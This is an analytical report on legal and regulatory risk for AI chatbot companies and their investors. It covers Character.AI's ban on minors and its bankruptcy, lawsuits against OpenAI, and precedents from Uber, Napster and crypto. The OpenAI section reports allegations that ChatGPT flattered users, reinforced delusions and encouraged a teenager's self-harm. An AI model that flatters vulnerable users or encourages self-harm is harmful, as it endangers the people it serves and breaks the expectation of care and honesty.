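Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI attributed its ban on children talking to its chatbots partly to questions from regulators. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) cited pressure from lawmakers and "a raft of lawsuits". The company's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said it wanted to set an example for the industry.

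No law in force required Character.AI's ban. California's statute, which took effect in January 2026, required a plan for handling suicidal users and regular reminders to minors that they were talking to a machine. Only the Senate bill would have required a ban. The company had not imposed one in the year after Garcia sued or the five months after Conway's ruling, so politicians probably determined the timing. But the lawsuits had helped get the politicians' attention by putting private chats on the public record.

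The ban may also have cost Character.AI less than further lawsuits would have. According to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*, Anand said that fewer than 10% of about 20 million monthly users reported being under 18. The company's revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, so if minors had brought in a tenth of it, losing them would have cost at most $6.4 million a year. A few serious lawsuits could easily cost more. The true cost of the ban was probably higher, because the company had not been checking ages and, in September 2024, its interim chief executive had partly blamed slower growth on the start of the school year.

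### The bankruptcy and the auction

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Anand had left for Disney the month before, and the new chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

Character.AI's operating costs alone could have bankrupted it. From January to August 2026 it spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, or about $9.5 million a month in total, according to figures from Adams's court declaration in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Even a month of record revenue would have left it $4.2 million short before legal costs. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company told the court its legal costs contributed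 to the bankruptcy but the business was unsustainable even without them. The lawsuits may also have hurt the company indirectly by driving away staff and teenage users, which these figures don't measure.

| Date | What set the price | Value |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Funding round | $1 billion |
| August 2024 | Buyout of the venture investors | $2.5 billion |
| Mid-2025 | Talks with possible new investors | More than $1 billion |
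| December 2026 | Bankruptcy auction | About $52 million |

The last figure combines two bids. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs, a company backed by the investment firm Octave Advisors, opened the bidding for the Character.ai app at $10 million. It won with just over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney, which had ordered the startup in 2025 to stop using its characters, will pay $20 million for a licence to some of the startup's technology and for certain legal claims. The bankruptcy court must approve both sales and has set a hearing for December 7 and 8.

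Old lawsuits explain less of this collapse than the table might suggest. A buyer in an American bankruptcy sale normally takes the assets free of most earlier claims against the company. The bidders were therefore valuing the app largely without its past liabilities, and the winner still offered only 3% of the 2023 valuation. Forced sales tend to bring low prices, and a new owner faces the risk of further injuries and new state laws. Even so, someone should have bid more than $32 million if the old lawsuits had been the only problem with a billion-dollar business.

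Smirks and Pangs will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18, according to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). This term of the sale looks like a response to legal risk. Forty-two attorneys general had moved to block the sale over children's privacy, counting 2.1 million minors' accounts among more than 21 million American accounts.

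The sale will raise little, if anything, beyond the company's debts, which Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts at more than $50 million. Creditors are paid before shareholders, so the employees who took over the company will probably get little or nothing. Any family that has not yet settled has to claim alongside the other creditors. The venture funds are not creditors and no longer own shares.

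### The suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024, according to Tyson & Mendes, a law firm. His parents sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him to harm himself. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death. It told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The repeated directions to seek help could support either side, since a jury might ask why the chatbot continued the conversation after detecting the danger so many times.

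Seven more suits followed in November. According to the National Law Review, a San Francisco court in February 2026 coordinated twelve cases in which the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market and that the chatbot's "sycophantic design" reinforced users' delusions and suicidal thoughts. The table lists the main changes to ChatGPT alongside the legal events.

| Date | Legal or political event | Change to ChatGPT |
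|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | OpenAI withdraws an update that made ChatGPT flatter users |
| August 4, 2025 | – | Reminders to take breaks |
| August 26, 2025 | Raine's parents sue | OpenAI says it will add parental controls |
| September 16, 2025 | Raine's father testifies in the Senate | OpenAI announces a system that estimates users' ages |
| September 29, 2025 | – | Parental controls launch |
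| November 2025 | Seven more suits | – |
| January 2026 | California's chatbot law takes effect | Age estimation begins |
| February 2026 | Court coordinates twelve suits | OpenAI retires the GPT-4o model |

Parental controls are the change most likely to have resulted from a lawsuit. OpenAI promised them on the day the Raines sued and delivered them about a month later. But The New York Times published the family's story on the day the suit was filed, so the effects of the suit and the press coverage can't be separated. Lawsuits had less to do with other changes. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update within days because users complained, months before any of these suits, and it introduced break reminders three weeks before the Raines filed.

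Age estimation also had a commercial purpose, because it lets a company restrict its product for children while loosening it for adults. In October 2025 Sam Altman said that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health, and that it now planned to relax the rules and allow erotica for verified adults. The lawsuits may have made restrictions for children more urgent, but OpenAI still announced looser rules for adults.

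The lawsuits' influence is least clear in the retirement of GPT-4o, the model in many of the complaints. Before the Raines sued, OpenAI had already removed it once, in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, and restored it within days after users protested. When OpenAI later retired the model, it said that few people still chose it. Companies routinely replace old models, so OpenAI's own plans were probably the main cause, though the pending suits gave it another reason not to give in to protests a second time.

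A lawsuit can also change how a company treats a single user. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend was using ChatGPT to harass her, and Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep his account locked until a hearing in May. The order clearly required OpenAI to keep the account locked, but the company had already suspended it, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

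Plaintiffs kept filing new suits after these changes, partly because each suit concerns past conduct. Paul Hebert sued in May 2026, alleging that OpenAI did not respond to four warnings about suicide that he sent in 2025, according to Tech Observer's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm*.

### Subpoenas from the Federal Trade Commission

In 2025 the FTC questioned Character.AI, OpenAI and five other companies as part of a study, which carries no penalty by itself. In 2026 it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible breaches of consumer-protection law. The changes to ChatGPT in the table all came before the subpoenas, so the subpoenas cannot have caused them.

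For investors, the changes a regulator can order matter more than any fine. FTC orders typically last twenty years and can force a company to delete its models, as Everalbum had to. An order dictating how ChatGPT or Claude may respond to a distressed user would apply to the whole product, whereas a jury's award concerns one family. Either would reduce the company's value, and limited liability does not protect shareholders from that loss.

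### What the dates can and cannot prove

Case histories like these can show that a change followed a lawsuit, and sometimes what reason the company gave, but not what the company would have done if nobody had sued. In August 2025 Reuters revealed internal rules that had allowed Meta's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Within weeks Meta was training them to avoid romantic conversations and talk of self-harm with teenagers, apparently because of the news story and the anger of several senators rather than a lawsuit.

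Companies also consider lawsuits when they explain safety changes. US federal courts do not let plaintiffs use a later safety fix to prove that the earlier product was defective, because lawmakers did not want to discourage repairs. California's state courts, which are hearing most of the OpenAI cases, allow such evidence in strict liability claims. OpenAI therefore has a reason to present each change as already planned. Character.AI had a reason to credit regulators rather than the plaintiffs it was still fighting, because it needed to please regulators.

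Lawsuits probably also deter companies that nobody has sued, but case histories leave those companies out almost entirely. A founder who read about Garcia and decided not to build a companion app for teenagers would leave no trace in court records or the press.

### Funding after the claims

Character.AI comes closest to being a startup that could not raise money because of injury claims. In mid-2025 its executives talked to investors about raising a few hundred million dollars at a valuation above $1 billion, and also discussed a sale, The Information reported. The company never announced such a round, and fourteen months later it was bankrupt. Those investors would have seen the lawsuits and Conway's recent ruling, but also that the company had lost its founders, relied on other developers' models, and spent about $10 million a month on computing, roughly twice its best month's revenue.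 Any of these was a good reason to decline, and none of the investors has publicly explained the decision. It is also unclear how much the lawsuits lowered the valuation under discussion, because the $2.5 billion valuation in 2024 was for a company that still had Shazeer.

The lawsuits have had no visible effect on OpenAI's funding. Investors valued the company at $300 billion in March 2025 and at $500 billion in a sale of employees' shares that October, about five weeks after the Raines sued. If each of the twelve coordinated cases cost $50 million, the total would be $600 million, or 0.12% of the October valuation. The risk is larger if such claims become routine. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. One suit a day at $10 million each would cost about $3.7 billion a year,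 which an investor would have to treat as a running cost of the business.

Some plaintiffs now want to hold investors liable. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), filed in July against OpenAI and Altman, also lists "John Doe Investors 1-10" as defendants, a placeholder for unidentified people or firms. Owning shares would not make them liable. A plaintiff would have to show that particular investors did something wrong, such as pressing OpenAI to release a model before it was safe. That would be hard to prove, but selling shares would not protect an investor from a claim over its own conduct, even though it let Character.AI's early backers avoid losses.

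## Earlier cases: ride-hailing, home-sharing, file-sharing and crypto

Older industries can show how investors fare over the whole life of a legally doubtful business, while most lawsuits against AI companies are too recent to do so. Uber's early backers made billions of dollars from a service that broke taxi rules in many cities, while Napster's backers lost their money and were then sued themselves.

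### Business plans that depend on changing the law

In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, the law professors Barry and Pollman (2016) studied companies that enter a business knowing they will have to change the law to succeed. Tesla, for example, intended from the start to sell cars directly to drivers, which many states prohibited. This differs from ordinary lobbying, such as American carmakers' long fight against fuel-efficiency rules, because those companies were not founded on a plan to repeal the rules.

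Companies like these tend to start in a legal grey area without asking permission. They argue that lawmakers can't have meant an old rule to cover a technology that did not exist when they wrote it. Some investors openly approve. Marc Andreessen of a16z said in 2013 that one of his lawyers expected regulators to fight over who controlled bitcoin, and that the "VC's job is to sneak through the fight". Yishan Wong, an angel investor and former chief executive of Reddit, argued that if the violation is minor, a company's officers "bear little personal risk besides opportunity cost".

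The next step is to grow "too big to ban" before regulators react. Uber sometimes cut fares so far that it was paying people to ride, but it gained riders who might complain if a city tried to remove the service.

Uber then asked those riders for help. In 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed limiting its growth, and Uber added a "de Blasio" view to its app that predicted a 25-minute wait for a car. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days. The mayor dropped the plan, though the city did cap the number of cars in 2018. After Virginia regulators ordered Uber to stop operating, the company sent customers the contact details of the official responsible and hired lobbyists. Within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told regulators to leave Uber's drivers alone.

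Barry and Pollman think these tactics work best for a company that can add users cheaply, contacts them often and serves both rich and poor. The law involved matters as much as the product. A business can treat a modest fine as an expense, but few executives will risk prison, and that threat has made mobile-payment startups more cautious about licensing rules. Angry voters can also put more pressure on elected officials than on federal judges, who have their jobs for life.

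City and state rules are also easier to change than national ones, partly because local politics is cheaper. Candidates for mayor of New York had spent about $30 million by two months before the 2013 election, compared with about $7 billion for all the federal elections of 2012. A single national decision can ruin a startup, much as a single ruling can hurt a fund's whole portfolio, but a startup that faces separate decisions in 100 cities can stop spending where it is losing and use its early wins to persuade other cities.

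None of this helps against private plaintiffs. Kang, also a law professor, points out in *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* that competitors and injured customers who can sue have no reason to care whether a company is popular. Kang is more sympathetic to the strategy than most of its critics, and argues that Uber forced governments to ask the public about taxi rules that had mostly protected existing taxi firms, and the public sometimes said no.

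### Uber

County rules in Miami made passengers book a hired car at least an hour ahead and pay more than three times the taxi rate. Uber operated anyway, with more than 10,000 drivers, and paid their fines and impound fees. When the chair of the county commission, a former taxi driver, proposed a strict law in 2016, Uber threatened to leave and asked customers to write in. He withdrew the proposal within days, and the county soon legalised the service.

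Austin had the opposite outcome the same year. The city put its ride-hailing rules to a public vote, and Uber and Lyft lost 56% to 44% and left. Kang attributes the result to how little residents relied on the apps, since three-quarters of them commuted by car. Smaller companies that accepted the rules filled the gap. Uber returned in 2017, after the Texas legislature passed a state law overriding the city's. Uber also left Hungary in 2016 and Denmark in 2017 after both tightened their laws, and it stayed away from each for years.

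The fines and settlements were small relative to the company's size. The table lists five large settlements over taxi rules or the status and pay of drivers.

| Year | Claimant | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Drivers in California and Massachusetts who said they were employees | $20 million |
| 2022 | New Jersey, for unpaid unemployment and disability contributions | $100 million |
| 2023 | New York's attorney general, over drivers' pay | $290 million |
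| 2024 | Australian taxi and hire-car operators | A$272 million (about US$178 million) |
| 2024 | Massachusetts's attorney general, over drivers' status | $148 million |

The five settlements total about $736 million, or 1% of Uber's roughly $75 billion valuation when it listed its shares in May 2019. The Australian case fits Kang's caveat, because the taxi operators were private claimants and Uber's popularity could not deter them. Four of the five settlements came after the listing, when early investors could already sell. Benchmark, which led an $11 million round in 2011, owned about 11% of Uber at the listing, a stake worth nearly $7 billion.

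A rule that made drivers employees would have cost Uber far more, because it would have had to pay every year. California passed such a law in 2019, and in August 2020 a judge ordered Uber and Lyft to comply. Several app companies then spent about $200 million supporting Proposition 22, a ballot measure that let them keep treating drivers as contractors in return for some benefits, including minimum earnings. About 59% of voters approved it that November, and California's Supreme Court upheld it in 2024.

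Uber was already a public company, so its share price gives a rough idea of what the vote was worth. The shares rose about 14% the next day, while the Nasdaq index rose about 4%, and the extra ten percentage points added roughly $6 billion to Uber's value. If investors had thought either result was equally likely, half of the benefit was already in the price, so they valued winning at about $12 billion more than losing. These figures are approximate because the national election on the same day also moved technology shares, but even a tenth of the $6 billion gain would have been three times what all the companies together spent on the campaign.

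Besides discounting for legal risk, ignoring it or passing it on, investors can pay to make the bad outcome less likely. Pollman's *The Rise of Regulatory Affairs in Innovative Startups*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes a leading venture firm that set up a policy and regulatory affairs group to help its companies deal with lawmakers, and other startups that recruited former politicians to their boards. An investor who expects these efforts to succeed will pay more for a company than one who takes the law as fixed, and an outsider would find it hard to tell that investor from one who had ignored the law.

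### Airbnb and Homejoy

Airbnb, which lets people rent out their homes to travellers, followed a similar plan. In 2015 it spent $8.4 million to defeat Proposition F, a San Francisco measure to restrict short-term rentals. More than 2,000 volunteers knocked on 285,000 doors, and its advertisements featured residents who rented out rooms to support elderly parents or pay for childcare. Voters rejected the measure by about ten percentage points.

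Airbnb's later record is worse. New York began enforcing a strict registration law in September 2023, and most of the city's short-term listings disappeared. The same year, Airbnb agreed to pay Italy €576 million over taxes on landlords' rental income. Uber's passengers and drivers both wanted the service to continue, but Airbnb also affects voters who are long-term tenants and may blame it for higher rents.

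Airbnb's investors did very well despite this. Sequoia Capital first invested $585,000 in 2009, and its stake was worth more than $10 billion when the company listed in December 2020. Sequoia had invested more in between, so its return was lower than the ratio of those two figures, but it was still enough to cover the losses on a great many failed startups.

Homejoy, which connected customers with house cleaners, closed in 2015 while facing lawsuits from cleaners who said they were employees. Its chief executive called the suits the deciding factor because they made it harder to raise money. Uber faced the same claim and survived. As with Ross, the legal search startup, weak finances may have mattered as much as the law. Still, anyone who judges the strategy by Uber and Airbnb alone will overestimate how often it works.

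### Napster

Napster had many of the advantages on Barry and Pollman's list. It was software, it spread quickly, and more than 40 million people used it to copy music from one another's computers. But the law against it was federal copyright law, which record companies could enforce themselves by suing. They did so in December 1999. Hummer Winblad Venture Partners, a San Francisco firm, invested $13 million the following year, so it knew about the suit. The German media group Bertelsmann, which owned one of the record companies suing Napster, began lending it $85 million in late 2000 in the hope of turning it into a licensed service. Court orders shut Napster down in July 2001, and it filed for bankruptcy in 2002.

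With almost nothing left to collect from Napster, copyright owners sued its backers. In April 2003 Universal and EMI sued Hummer Winblad and two of its partners, arguing that people who control a business based on infringement should face the consequences, according to InternetNews' *Napster's VC Firm Sued* (2003). According to Out-Law's *Music publishers sue Bertelsmann for $17 billion over Napster funding*, a group of music publishers and songwriters sued Bertelsmann for that amount. Lawyers interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Defunct Napster's Saga Back in Court* saw the cases as a threat to limited liability. Venture experts told the newspaper they knew of no earlier case in which a court had held investors liable.

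Hummer Winblad, a Napster investor, argued that Napster's users did the copying, so Napster was liable only for helping them. The firm said investors could at most have helped Napster, and that copyright law does not punish such indirect help. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel accepted the principle in July 2004 but let the suit proceed. Ropes & Gray's *Investors Face Potential Liability for Napster's Copyright Infringement* (2004) explains that the plaintiffs alleged more than funding. One of Hummer Winblad's partners, Hank Barry, had been Napster's chief executive, and the firm allegedly controlled the board. Bertelsmann was the only remaining source of money and had convened an internal group to decide whether Napster should keep running. Patel did not say how much control would make an investor liable, and she did not discuss limited liability.

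The last omission makes some sense, because limited liability protects shareholders from the company's debts, and the plaintiffs were accusing these shareholders of infringing copyright themselves. The cases settled before any court decided whether they had.

| Claimant against Bertelsmann | Settlement |
|---|---|
| Universal | $60 million |
| EMI | Undisclosed; $50 million to $150 million, according to people familiar with it |
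| Warner | $110 million |
| Music publishers | $130 million |

The first two rows come from the Los Angeles Times' *Napster lawsuits near resolution*, the third from Urda's *Latest Napster Deal To Cost Bertelsmann $110M* (2007), and the last from the Los Angeles Times' *Bertelsmann to end Napster spat*. The total is disputed. Techdirt's *Bertelsmann Agrees To Pay One More Time* (2007) puts it at about $300 million, the sum of the three published figures. That would be right if the $110 million covered both Warner and EMI, as the Los Angeles Business Journal reported. But Warner disclosed the figure in a regulatory filing, where a company would normally report only its own receipts, so EMI's payment was probably additional. In that case, Bertelsmann paid between $350 million and $450 million, or four to five times what it had lent.

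The publishers accepted less than 1% of the $17 billion they had claimed, so the amount claimed is a poor guide to a settlement. But an investor who put its maximum loss at $85 million would have been badly wrong. *End In Sight For Hummer Winblad In Napster Saga* (Urda, 2006) reports that Hummer Winblad reached a tentative settlement with Universal and EMI in December 2006, but gives no sum.

### Why Veoh's investors escaped

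Universal tried the same approach against Veoh, a video-sharing site similar to YouTube. It sued Veoh in 2007 and added three of its investors as defendants in 2008. The trial judge twice dismissed the claims against the investors. WilmerHale, the law firm that represented two of them, wrote in *Shelter Capital and Spark Capital Prevail in Copyright Lawsuit* that the rulings clarified which conduct is safe for venture firms and which is risky.

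In *UMG Recordings v. Shelter Capital Partners* (2013), the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit agreed with the trial judge. Universal conceded that funding alone does not make an investor liable, but argued that the three funds together held three of Veoh's five board seats and used that majority to direct its spending. The court replied that Universal had not alleged that the funds agreed to act together. Without such an agreement, it reasoned, none of them controlled the company, and holding them liable anyway would let a plaintiff sue any group of directors who happened to make up a majority. The court distinguished Napster, where Bertelsmann had been the only available source of money.

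A typical venture fund with one board seat is therefore fairly safe, at least in the western states the Ninth Circuit covers. The decision is less reassuring for a fund whose partner becomes chief executive, or for a large company that keeps a startup alive on its own.

The judges also worried that if the 1998 law that shields websites from liability for what users upload protected Veoh but not its investors, investors "might hesitate to provide the necessary funding". Investors may have hesitated anyway, because although Veoh won its case, it had already filed for bankruptcy in 2010, and its founder blamed the cost of the suit.

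After Universal and EMI sued Hummer Winblad, the head of the National Venture Capital Association told a senator that such suits deterred investment in new technology. The evidence for this is mixed. File-sharing became a bad investment. Grokster shut down after losing in the Supreme Court, and the company behind Kazaa agreed to pay record labels $115 million, according to Out-Law. But Sequoia backed YouTube in 2005, a year after Patel's ruling, and Google bought it for $1.65 billion in 2006. Investors also funded Aereo, which streamed broadcast television over the internet and built its system around a 2008 ruling in favour of the cable company Cablevision. Aereo lost in the Supreme Court in 2014 and went bankrupt after failing to persuade Congress or regulators to help.

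### Crypto

Cryptocurrency companies also faced a federal threat, but from a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under American law, an asset is a security if people put money into a common enterprise expecting to profit from the efforts of others. Anyone who sells securities to the public must register them or qualify for an exemption, and most issuers of crypto tokens had done neither. The SEC argued that many tokens were securities. It sued the payments company Ripple in 2020, and the exchanges Binance and Coinbase on consecutive days in June 2023. Coinbase's shares fell 12% the day it was sued.

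Some of Coinbase's early investors sold well before the SEC sued it. Union Square Ventures led a $5 million round in the company in 2013 and sold about $1.8 billion of shares when it listed in April 2021, more than two years before the suit. The SEC had let Coinbase list, and buyers in 2021, who evidently didn't expect a suit that would threaten most of its business, bore the loss when it came.

The industry responded by spending on elections. Fairshake, a political fund financed mainly by Coinbase, Ripple and a16z, spent about $130 million on the 2024 congressional races, including about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of crypto, who lost his seat. Donald Trump, who had courted the industry, won the presidency. In February 2025 the SEC dropped its case against Coinbase without a penalty and closed its investigation of Uniswap Labs, which develops a popular trading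 service. It dropped the Binance case in May. In July Congress passed a law regulating stablecoins, tokens designed to hold a fixed value.

This is a large exception to Barry and Pollman's view that national law is hard to change, though they allow for luck. Their example of a rapid federal win is the 1977 deregulation of air cargo, which Federal Express obtained partly because its largest rival unexpectedly changed sides. Crypto needed a favourable result in a presidential election. Most of the change was also in enforcement, not statutes. Barry and Pollman note that a regulator's credible promise not to enforce a law is as good for a company as repeal, but no SEC chair can bind the next one. Other agencies also kept the money they had collected. Binance had agreed in 2023 to pay $4.3 billion over money-laundering and sanctions offences.

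A change in SEC policy does not stop private suits either, and two such suits named venture funds. In the first, people who had bought worthless tokens through Uniswap's trading service, and did not know who had issued them, sued Uniswap's developer and three of its investors, Paradigm, a16z and Union Square Ventures. Judge Katherine Polk Failla dismissed the case in August 2023, comparing it to suing the developer of a self-driving car because somebody used the car to rob a bank. In February 2025 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of the federal claims and returned the state-law claims to Failla.

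The second case went worse for the investors. Lido pools customers' cryptocurrency to earn rewards, and it is run by an online organisation governed by holders of its LDO token rather than by a company. Andrew Samuels bought LDO tokens, lost money and sued. In November 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria held that Samuels had adequately alleged that Lido was a general partnership. Under California law, people who run a business together for profit form a general partnership by default, even if they did not intend to, and each partner is personally liable for its debts. Chhabria let the claims continue against the investors Paradigm, a16z and Dragonfly, which had allegedly taken part in running Lido, and dismissed those against Robot Ventures, whose alleged role was too small.

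Chhabria ruled on whether the allegations were sufficient, not on whether they were true. But shareholders have limited liability because they own shares in a company, so an investor in a business that avoids forming one may have to pay claimants from its own assets.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Main legal threat | Loss | Did the law change? | Were investors exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
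| Uber | City and state rules; drivers' status | About $736 million in five settlements | Yes, in most American cities and in California | No |
| Airbnb | City limits on short lets; taxes | €576 million in Italy; most short lets in New York | Some wins, then stricter rules | No |
| Napster | Record companies' copyright suits | The whole company | No | Yes; Bertelsmann paid $300 million or more |
| Veoh | Universal's copyright suit | The whole company, although it won | No | Sued, but the courts dismissed the claims |
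| Crypto | SEC enforcement; buyers' suits | Nothing for Coinbase; $4.3 billion for Binance | Enforcement largely stopped; one new law | Sued over Uniswap and Lido, with different results |

These five cases were chosen because they are famous, so they cannot be used to estimate a new startup's odds. They do suggest that who the opponent is matters more than the size of the claim. Uber, Airbnb and, in the end, Coinbase mostly faced officials who could change their minds, while Napster faced rivals who wanted it closed and did not need anyone's votes.

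### AI money in politics

AI investors have copied the crypto industry's approach. In August 2025 a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, with more than $100 million. Super PACs are political funds that may spend unlimited sums but may not give money to candidates. One of the network's two leaders had advised Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC. The network's main aim was to stop states from regulating AI, according to Stan (2026) in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, though these covered subjects as different as deepfakes and biased hiring software.

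Much of the AI industry wants pre-emption, a federal law that overrides state laws. Ride-hailing companies similarly asked state legislatures to override city rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. An attempt to add similar language to the annual defence bill failed that autumn. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' broadband funding. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move of this kind since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

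In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a compromise draft bill that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the bill within hours, and labour unions and consumer groups objected. A safety group complained to Roll Call that it did too little about advanced AI. Investors thus learned that pre-emption, if Congress ever agreed to it, would probably come with federal rules.

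The industry's election spending had one clear success when Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state AI law, lost the Democratic primary for Congress in June. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two largest AI political networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, $21.3 million of it on that race. These totals include money spent supporting Bores, because the second network, Public First, favours regulation. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

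Crypto and AI super PACs together spent $250 million over the campaign, and the general election went badly for them. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that most of the races they entered were for safe seats, but nearly three-quarters of the money went to competitive ones. Their side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. The AI groups' largest general-election bet failed in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Molly White tracks both industries' political spending and is a critic of both, but anyone can check these results. Money given to certain winners may still buy goodwill, and the prospect of a well-funded opponent may frighten legislators who never face one.

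Smith and colleagues (2026) report in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the midterms, which will give Democrats control of both chambers. They suggest that investors were pricing in the new Congress. If so, this would be one of the largest discounts for regulatory risk on record. But Democrats might also change taxes or trade policy, and share prices had been high, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to concern about AI rules.

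### Where the comparison with AI holds

State laws on chatbots are the closest match to the taxi rules that Uber fought. Elected officials write them, and ChatGPT has far more users than Uber had in 2015. But the theory needs users who will defend the product, and Americans are wary of AI. Tusk Ventures' *For AI, the Worm Has Turned* cites a March 2026 survey in which 17% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect and 42% a negative one. It warns AI companies that donations and attack ads will not be "nearly enough" to stop regulation, and that today's rules are probably the loosest they will ever see. The firm's founder, Bradley Tusk, knows the strategy well because he helped Uber fight city regulators, taking his fee in shares. He also sells political advice to startups, which gives him a reason to warn them about regulation.

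Whether users will oppose a rule also depends on what it takes away from them. Uber could tell riders that a politician was about to take away their ride home. A law that requires a chatbot to check ages or remind users that it is a machine takes nothing away from most adults, so few will write to their legislator about it. A ban might provoke more opposition, as the protests over GPT-4o suggest.

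Tusk Ventures suggests that startups propose standards that their own product already meets, and ideally ones that no competitor's product meets, so that regulation becomes a barrier to competitors. The Dutch investor Herman Kienhuis made a milder version of this argument about the EU's AI Act. If many founders follow the advice, regulation could raise the value of some companies exposed to it and lower the value of others.

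Copyright claims over training data look more like the case against Napster. The plaintiffs are private, the courts are federal, and the statutory damages are the same. Pre-empting state laws would not help developers, since copyright is already federal law. But AI developers have three advantages over Napster. They have a serious fair-use defence, which two judges have accepted. Some copyright owners now prefer a licence to a shutdown, as Warner did with Suno. And the largest developers can afford to settle. Anthropic agreed to pay authors more than three times the highest estimate of what Bertelsmann paid over Napster. A small startup sued by a direct competitor has neither of the last two advantages, and may fail before a court rules on its fair-use defence.

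Crypto is the nearest precedent for federal support for AI companies. The Trump administration supports OpenAI on fair use, as it supported Coinbase on securities law, and a later administration could reverse either position. The SEC could drop the Coinbase case because it was the plaintiff, but the government is only an adviser in the copyright suits, and Judge Stein is free to disagree with it.

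The earlier cases are least comparable to AI companies' injury suits. A company can't dismiss families who say a chatbot contributed to a child's death as defenders of an outdated rule or a cartel, or answer them by pointing to satisfied users. Uber faced claims over crashes and assaults, but states made it carry large insurance policies for rides, and comparable coverage is mostly unavailable to AI companies.

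A venture fund with a minority stake and one seat on an AI company's board is in the same position as Veoh's backers. AI startups are nearly always corporations, so the reasoning in the Lido case should not apply to their investors. Napster is most relevant to large technology companies that supply most of a startup's money or computing and influence what it releases. A plaintiff would have to prove that they controlled those releases, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon have strong commercial reasons to want that control.

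## Statistical studies of law and venture investment

Case histories such as those of Uber and Napster leave out the startups that nobody funded. Economists have tried to measure the missing investment by comparing funding across hundreds or thousands of companies before and after a change in the law. The most careful studies examine a 2008 copyright ruling and the EU's privacy law, while research on AI laws is newer and weaker.

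These studies measure different kinds of deterrence. Suppose investors respond to a privacy law by moving $100 million from advertising startups to security startups. The law has discouraged projects that put privacy at risk, which may be what lawmakers wanted. A researcher who looks only at advertising startups will find a large fall in investment, but one who looks at all startups will find no change.

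### The Cablevision ruling

In 2006 the cable company Cablevision announced a video recorder that kept customers' programmes on the company's servers instead of in a box under the television. Television and film companies sued and won at trial in March 2007, but the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, in New York, reversed the decision in August 2008. The ruling encouraged Aereo and also mattered to cloud computing companies, which store customers' copies of films and songs and feared similar suits.

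In *Lost in the Clouds*, Lerner and Rafert (2015) estimated how much the ruling raised venture investment in cloud companies. They found 243 cloud companies in a commercial database of venture deals and compared funding in the ten quarters before the ruling with funding in the ten quarters from July 2008. Investors had told them that they were fearful partly because of the suits against Napster's backers.

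American cloud companies raised more money after the ruling, but they might have done so anyway because cloud computing was growing quickly. Lerner and Rafert used difference-in-differences to separate the ruling's effect from that growth. The method compares the change in the group an event affected with the change in a similar group it did not affect, in this case European cloud companies.

| Average venture investment per quarter | Before the ruling | After the ruling | Change |
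|---|---|---|---|
| US cloud companies | $131.0 million | $184.7 million | +$53.7 million |
| EU cloud companies | $7.0 million | $8.9 million | +$1.9 million |

Subtracting the European change from the American one leaves $51.8 million a quarter, or $518 million over ten quarters. That figure is the effect of the ruling only if American investment would otherwise have grown by the same dollar amount as European investment, an assumption called parallel trends. If American investment would instead have grown by the same percentage as European investment, 27%, it would have reached about $167 million a quarter without the ruling, and the total gain would be about $180 million.

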